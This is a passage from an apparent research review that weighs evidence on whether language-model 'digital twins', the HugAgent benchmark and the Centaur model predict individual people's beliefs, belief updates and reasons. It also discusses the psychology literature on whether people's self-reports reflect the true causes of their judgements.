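For an experiment, the relevant correlation is between twins' and people's answers among those who saw the same version of the question. Twins can reproduce the average difference between a version about lives saved and one about lives lost without predicting how individual readers of the same version will differ. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experimental comparisons from Twin-2K-500 and found that success at one often did not go with success at the other. The effect of framing was fairly close, at 0.76 standard deviations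 among people and 0.94 among twins, but the correlation within each version was 0.003. In an experiment on whether people respond to proportions more than to absolute numbers, the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the 12, but the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

The median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the 12 were below 0.10. Three of the comparisons measured something close to a belief: an estimate of a quantity after seeing a high or low number, the probability that a described person belongs to a certain profession, and, in the Linda problem, the probability that a woman called Linda is a bank teller. Their correlations were −0.008, 0.033 and 0.031. Even unlimited predictions would have reduced the human sample needed by no more than about 0.1 per cent in any of these three.

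Wang and colleagues then simulated a common problem, in which a study recruits only 90 per cent of its planned sample. Making up the missing tenth requires a correlation of about 0.32, the square root of 0.1. The twins never made up the difference in 500 simulated shortfalls for each of the 12 comparisons. When the researchers repeated the test with a planned sample of only 128, the twins succeeded in at most 17.8 per cent of attempts, in the experiment with the correlation of 0.26. That correlation is below what the smaller design needs, so the successes depended on samples in which it happened to look stronger than it was.

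### Predicting beliefs about the other party

The twins' records often had no obvious connection to these experiments, so Wang and colleagues added a test that should have favoured the models. An earlier study had asked 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans how warmly they felt towards each party, how human they considered its members, and how they thought the other side would answer. Each side thought the other was roughly twice as hostile as it reported being. The models were told each person's party, which bears directly on this false belief about the other side.

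Of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation with individual answers, at 0.22. GPT-4.1 mini and two versions of Qwen reached about 0.19, and the smallest Llama was close to zero. In the most favourable calculation, the best model would have cut the variance by 6.9 per cent. When the researchers estimated λ from a limited number of answers, as they would have to in practice, adding the predictions often made the estimate less precise. These figures average over people's own attitudes and their beliefs about the other side, so they don't show how well the models predicted the beliefs alone.

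A version of Qwen, not GPT-5.4, came closest to the human averages, so the best model depends on whether researchers want to predict averages or individuals. Fuller descriptions of people didn't reliably help. Compared with a list of nine facts, a summary of the person's wider survey record brought GPT-5.4's averages closer to the human result but moved the newer Qwen model's further away.

Correcting the predictions with human answers did bring the averages closer to the original study's result. GPT-5.4's uncorrected predictions for a different group, the Democrats and Republicans in Twin-2K-500, differed from that result by about 26 points. A correction learned from 500 of the original study's answers reduced the difference to under 4 points. However, the Twin-2K-500 participants were never asked these questions, so the corrected predictions agree with the original study but may still be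 wrong about the Twin-2K-500 group.

### The case for the twins

One reply from people who build twins is that the item mean is an unfair baseline. It is available only after other people have answered the question, whereas twins are mostly meant for questions nobody has asked yet. Ahn and colleagues note that some twin researchers have left such baselines out of their tests for this reason. The objection is sound when the aim is to predict an average, but it doesn't answer the finding that twins explain little of how people differ from the average, since that measure gives no credit for predicting the item mean.

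Another reply is that a twin needn't match its person exactly. Kinzinger and Hartmann write that twins should be close enough to be useful, meaning that each behaves as a similar person might and together they have the same overall statistics as the real group. Ahn and colleagues accept that a study of a population average doesn't need accurate predictions of individuals. Wang and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the accuracy Toubia and colleagues reported, and that weak twins may still help researchers generate hypotheses or try out a questionnaire. The dispute is mostly about whether a twin can stand in for a particular person.

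The strongest reply is that some twins do distinguish between people. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best twins, built from the German Socio-Economic Panel, reached a correlation of 0.59 across people between predicted and actual answers on held-out questions. Predicting the average answer for everyone can't raise this correlation, so the result is evidence that the twins capture information about individuals. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a question predicted with that correlation could need up to a third fewer respondents. Park and colleagues' interview-based models also clearly beat a baseline that gave everyone the most common answer.

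These results probably differ from the weaker ones because of what the questions were about. The German panel covers jobs, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, and knowing that someone has a full-time job and two small children makes it much easier to predict how they spend the rest of the week. In Park and colleagues' interviews, participants likewise stated or implied the answers to about half of the survey questions. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, where the average correlation was about 0.2, the questions were much less related to the record. If this explanation is right, both the stronger and weaker results can be correct, and a twin's accuracy on one set of questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

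The critical studies and Kinzinger and Hartmann's paper are all recent preprints. None of the critical studies used the strongest models of autumn 2026. Park and colleagues reran their work with one of those models, but on questions closely related to the interviews, so it is unclear whether better models would do much better on unrelated questions.

An evaluator's belief about a new piece of AI work falls somewhere between these cases. Nobody has asked the evaluator about that particular program before, and their age, politics and personality are unlikely to reveal whether they would spot a security hole in it. But professional evaluators judge hundreds of similar items. Developers could check those judgements against the code, and the resulting record of mistakes would be much more relevant than a life story.

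## Testing whether a model reasons as the person does

A record of an evaluator's past mistakes may predict the next one without revealing why it happens. Suppose Priya checks programs for security holes. Each of the last ten long programs had the same kind of hole near the end, and she missed it in nine of them. She may not recognise this kind of hole, or she may stop reading carefully after a few hundred lines. Either explanation predicts that she will miss the hole in the next such program, and a model built on either would have been right nine times out of ten.

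The explanations make different predictions when something changes:

| Change | If she doesn't recognise the hole | If she stops reading carefully |
|---|---|---|
| The hole is near the top | She misses it | She finds it |
| Someone shows her an example of such a hole | She starts finding them | She still misses those near the end |
| She reviews a long contract with a harmful clause on the last page | No prediction | She misses it |

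Moving the hole is an intervention, in which a researcher changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. If nobody moves it, a model can still predict whether she would have found it near the top, which is a counterfactual. The example of a hole tests how she responds to new evidence, and the contract tests whether an explanation carries over to another subject. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a model has the right reasons, because another explanation might predict the same results, but the tests can rule out explanations that fit her record.

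### Predicting how 54 people change their minds

In *HugAgent* (2025, revised 2026), Li, Mo and colleagues applied tests of this kind to opinions on three public policies: universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning rules that allow taller apartment buildings. The same group proposed GenMinds, the method for turning an interview into a causal graph. They recruited more than 120 people online and kept 54 after quality checks.

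Participants first filled in a questionnaire. They rated their support for each policy from 1 to 10, and how much reasons such as privacy or fairness mattered to them from 1 to 5. They then rated their support and some of the reasons again under hypothetical changes. The healthcare changes included a saving of $3,000 a year for each household and coverage of only essential services. The camera changes included deleting the footage after 48 hours.

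A chatbot also interviewed each participant, with 8 to 20 questions and answers. It built a causal graph from the answers and used the graph to choose each next question. It began with open requests such as "Tell me more about public safety". Once it had found at least three important concepts, it asked how they were connected, for example how privacy protection affected the person's support for surveillance.

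The benchmark has two tasks. In the 356 belief items, a model is given answers from a person's interview and predicts whether that person thinks some factor raises or lowers support for the policy. For example, one participant said that people would oppose a surveillance system they couldn't trust, and the model had to infer whether the participant thought more reliable technology would raise or lower support for cameras. In the 1,386 update items, the model predicts the person's new ratings after a hypothetical change. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 1 point on the five-point scale or 2 points on the ten-point scale. This is generous, since a model that always answered 3 on the five-point scale would be wrong only about people who answered 1 or 5.

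| Source of the predictions | Current beliefs correct (%) | Updates correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning setting) | 73.4 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.2 | 59.0 |
| Majority answer for everyone | 65.8 | 58.2 |
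| Random guess | 51.9 | 43.1 |

On current beliefs, the best models scored 7 to 9 points below people's consistency with their own answers. On updates, the best model scored 17 points below. Newer models did somewhat better than GPT-4o on updates but hardly differed from it on current beliefs. The newest models tested were from 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest models of autumn 2026 would do.

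The human figures come from only 13 people. Of the 54 participants, 18 repeated the tasks, and Li and colleagues dropped five whose demographic answers did not match. People who describe themselves consistently are probably also more careful about their opinions, so the human score may be higher than it would be for the whole group. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 80 to 90 on both tasks. The lower end is close to the best models' scores on current beliefs but 12 points above the best model's score on updates.

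Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5-mini barely beat the majority baseline on updates, which makes them look much weaker. But the baseline's figures are inconsistent. Its reported average error is 2.54 points on a five-point scale. If 58 per cent of its answers were within the tolerance of 1 point, the average error could not exceed about 2.3, even if every other answer were off by the maximum of 4 points. One of the two figures may come from a different calculation, so the comparison needs checking.

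### Why the updates are harder

Li and colleagues scored models separately on predicting whether a person's opinion would change and, if so, in which direction. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether an opinion changed 49 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the retested participants. It was right about the direction of a change 89 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the participants. Most of the models' mistakes were about whether an opinion changed, and the models tended to predict that people would keep their opinions.

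The combined score understates this weakness. GPT-4o's combined score on healthcare was 77 per cent, and the published figures match a formula that weights detecting a change at 30 per cent and identifying its direction at 70 per cent. A system that used such a model to decide when someone needed to hear a new fact would often wrongly conclude that the fact made no difference.

Longer interviews helped little. Going from five question-and-answer pairs to the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by about 5 points, with wide uncertainty, and changed accuracy on updates by at most 1 point. In a test on surveillance with 23 participants, the researchers kept the first seven pairs and replaced the rest with questions about the weather, and the predictions were as good as before. When they removed the first seven and kept the rest, accuracy fell sharply. The first few answers evidently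 contained most of the useful information about how these people would respond.

Li and colleagues also changed whose interview the model read, and on what subject.

| What GPT-4o knew | Current beliefs correct (%) | Updates correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's interview and survey answers on this subject | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| The person's interview on another subject | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| Somebody else's interview on this subject | 54.5 | 39.3 |
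| Demographic profile only | 58.5 | 39.8 |

In these controls, GPT-4o lost almost all its advantage when given another person's interview. That interview would have worked nearly as well if the model had been relying on general knowledge of the subject, so its predictions depended on information about the individual.

The loss of accuracy between subjects is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues take it to show that the models match words and ideas within a subject and have no consistent picture of how the person reasons. That may be right, but a perfect model of the person would lose accuracy too. Converse found that ordinary people's opinions on one issue are poor predictors of their opinions on another, and someone's views on cameras may contain few clues to their views on apartment buildings. Li and colleagues did not measure how well a human reader could make the same predictions, which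 would show how much of the loss the models could have avoided.

The evaluation also lacks a baseline that repeats each person's original ratings. GPT-4o predicted updates worse than random guessing when given only a demographic profile, so some of its improvement with the full record may have come from learning roughly where on the scale a person's answers lie. The baseline would capture that too, so comparing the models with it would show how much they add by predicting how people respond to the hypothetical changes.

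### The RECAP proposal

In the paper that introduced GenMinds, Li and colleagues proposed RECAP ("reconstructing causal paths"), an evaluation framework that would compare the reasoning itself, whereas HugAgent compares answers. Each test would start with a prompt on a morally or socially complex subject and real people's interview answers, in which annotators had marked the causal links. A model might then have to reconstruct a person's causal graph, explain the person's position or say what would follow from a hypothetical change.

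RECAP has three measures. Motif alignment is how similar the motifs in the model's graph, the small causal fragments that make it up, are to those in the person's graph. Belief coherence is how internally consistent the model's reasoning is. Counterfactual robustness is whether the model's beliefs change sensibly when the facts change. Li and colleagues also want models to use the same motifs on unrelated subjects, and to represent how reasoning differs among people from different backgrounds.

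The proposal comes without results, and each measure has a problem. Similar graphs can give quite different predictions. Suppose a model gets three of the four links in a person's graph right. If it misses the link from privacy to opposing cameras, it will wrongly predict that deleting footage sooner would not change the person's opinion. A model that missed a trivial link instead would get the same similarity score.

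A measure that rewards coherent beliefs would penalise a model for accurately representing someone with contradictory views, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' aim of "grounded incoherence". Evaluations should instead measure how closely the model's inconsistencies match the person's. Counterfactual robustness should also be judged against how the person actually updates, because people often don't update in the way a researcher would think sensible. In Jern and colleagues' experiment on diseases, many participants moved towards the middle when a Bayesian network predicted that they would become more certain. HugAgent's update items come closer to this standard because they compare the model's predicted change with the person's own report.

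### Centaur: ten million choices

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, usually better than theories designed for those experiments, but it does not include a theory of why people choose as they do. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all transcribed into English. A typical transcript contains instructions to choose between two slot machines, followed by each choice and the points it won.

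The researchers added parameters to Llama equal to 0.15 per cent of its original size and trained only those. They trained the model to assign a high probability to what people chose, and excluded the instructions and outcomes in the transcripts from the loss. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The scores below are average losses, −log P for each real choice, so lower is better.

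| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.64 for people's real choices, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. Centaur beat these models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur because the models had to predict the choices of people outside the data they were fitted to, whereas psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to some of a person's choices and test it on the rest.

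Binz and colleagues distinguish predicting behavior from explaining it. They describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, and they show how a model that only predicts can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts who differed in reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and was still simple enough to understand.

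### What Centaur's critics tested

Centaur predicts each choice after seeing all the choices the person has already made. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that this is much easier than simulating a participant from the beginning. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays better until the fiftieth play, when B becomes better. The player starts with A and switches to B on the fifty-sixth play. A model that always predicts the same choice as last time is wrong once in 99 predictions. If the same model has to play by itself, it never switches machines.

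Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play by itself, with its own choices in the record instead of a person's. In a task where the better machine changed, it adapted only weakly, and some simulated players never switched. Llama without Centaur's training predicted individual choices less well but switched more realistically. The simulated behaviour was compared with a simple learning model rather than with people, so this result is limited evidence about human behaviour. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people have to work out an unstated rule that later changes, Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made many more errors than human participants.

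The two groups of researchers disagree about how well Centaur reproduces people's behaviour on the horizon task, in which people choose between two machines and know how many choices they have left. People explore the less familiar machine more when they have longer to benefit from what they learn. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur by itself on this task and found that it earned an average reward close to people's (54.1 points against 52.8) and had a similar tendency to explore. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left, or people's improvement as they stopped exploring. Both findings could be correct, because simulated players can earn a realistic average without changing their behaviour at the right time.

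In another experiment, Liu and Ding (2025) removed information needed to understand the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, they describe three conditions: they removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J, or removed everything except the person's sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two tasks in the third. Xie and Zhu had already found, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that Centaur's performance stayed high when instructions lacked crucial information.

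Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies instead on statistical patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices. They acknowledge that removing the instructions made its predictions significantly worse in every test. Centaur was therefore using them to some extent. The order to choose J is also a weaker test than it seems, because the transcript then shows the participant choosing other letters, and a good predictor would infer that the participant was ignoring the order. The most informative result is that Centaur succeeded when given only the choices, because a model that doesn't know the task cannot be predicting people from their reasons for choosing.

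Science (2025) reported further objections, including that Centaur could recall more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. The digital twins erred in a similar way when they correctly answered questions that their human counterparts got wrong. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that the approach leads away from a theory of the mind, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He adds that Centaur's developers called it the first true unified model of human cognition in 2024 but tempered the claim when they published it in *Nature*.

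The developers' paper already described running Centaur by itself as a much stronger test than predicting the next choice. When it appeared, Binz also said that the model needed external validation, according to Whalen's *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. Later work gives some support for using Centaur in experiments, though not for treating it as an explanation. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories using 25 simulated Centaur participants in each experiment. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with people, which can expose a theory that fits only Centaur. They conclude that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans.

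### Whether people know their own reasons

Centaur's critics could compare it with a record of what people did. No such record exists of people's reasons, so researchers testing whether a model shares them usually ask the person. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't give the right answer. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

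Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation name whatever seems a plausible reason for such a choice, using ideas they share with everyone else, rather than looking inwards and finding the cause. As evidence, they cited studies in which observers who had only a description of the situation named much the same influences as the participants.

Experiments on choice blindness produced false explanations more directly. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they didn't notice, they readily explained a choice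 they hadn't made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

The same thing can happen with opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people fill in a survey on moral questions, then secretly reversed two of the statements so that the answers meant the opposite. When the researchers discussed the answers with them, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own, and many argued for it.

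The best-known defence of verbal reports is *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised in 1993), by the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. They held that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to while they do a task. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head can say "four times six is twenty-four, carry the two" as they go, and the report follows the steps of the calculation. But asking people afterwards why they did something may call for information they never attended to, in which case they have to guess. On this view, the shoppers' answers are not evidence against thinking aloud, since the shoppers were never thinking about position.

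Later evidence supports the distinction. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) reviewed 94 studies in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task. Asking people to explain themselves changed their performance, usually for the better. This implies that they reasoned differently in order to answer.

### Benchmarks that treat self-reports as the truth

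HugAgent's interviews have less of this protection than its description suggests. Li and colleagues call them think-aloud interviews and cite Ericsson and Simon, but many of the chatbot's questions ask people to explain what influences a concept and how strongly. The update items also ask people how a hypothetical change would affect their opinion, so the "correct" answer is the person's prediction about themselves. Someone might predict that deleting footage after 48 hours would raise her support for cameras from 4 to 8, but barely change her mind if her city adopted the rule.

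The human score doesn't remove this problem, because it measures whether people give the same answer twice. A shopper who credits the quality of the knit today will probably do so again in two weeks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reports don't give direct access to underlying cognitive processes, and that participants may simplify or rationalise. A high score on their benchmark can therefore show that a model predicts the reasons people give, but not that it has found the reasons that guide their judgements.

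Language models might even predict people's explanations more easily than the actual causes of their beliefs. If people explain themselves using widely shared ideas about what makes a good reason, a model trained on human writing will have learned those ideas. To detect this, researchers could ask strangers to guess each participant's reasons from the question alone. HugAgent's controls partly test for this, since GPT-4o did much worse without the person's own interview. This shows that people's reports differ in ways the model can use, but a mistaken account of one's own reasoning can be just as individual as an accurate one.

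In the GenMinds paper, Li and colleagues consider the objection that language models' invented reasons are no worse than people's own rationalisations. They reply that people's justifications, even imperfect ones, depend on memory, values and beliefs about causes, whereas a language model's don't. Choice blindness weakens this reply, because people justified choices they hadn't made when they should have remembered choosing differently. But it doesn't refute the reply. A man who praises the earrings in a photograph he didn't choose may really like earrings, and his remark could inform a model of his tastes even though it can't explain his choice.

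Researchers can avoid depending on self-reports by changing a possible cause and observing what the person does. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt did this for groups by changing one attitude and measuring others. This is harder with an individual, who can't both hear a piece of news and not hear it. But researchers can compare a person's judgements with each other if the person makes many similar ones. Suppose Priya reviews 100 more programs, and the researchers decide at random whether each hole goes near the top or near the end. If she finds 45 of the 50 near the top and 10 of the 50 near the end, position affects her judgement, whatever she says about it.

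She might say that the holes she missed were unusually subtle. A model fitted to her explanation would predict about equal success in both positions, since random placement makes the holes in each position equally subtle on average. A model that predicts 90 per cent near the top and 20 per cent near the end is better for interpreting her ratings, because it shows which of her approvals to check again. Her explanation would still matter if the aim were to help her write a code review policy, because the policy has to reflect reasons she is willing to defend.
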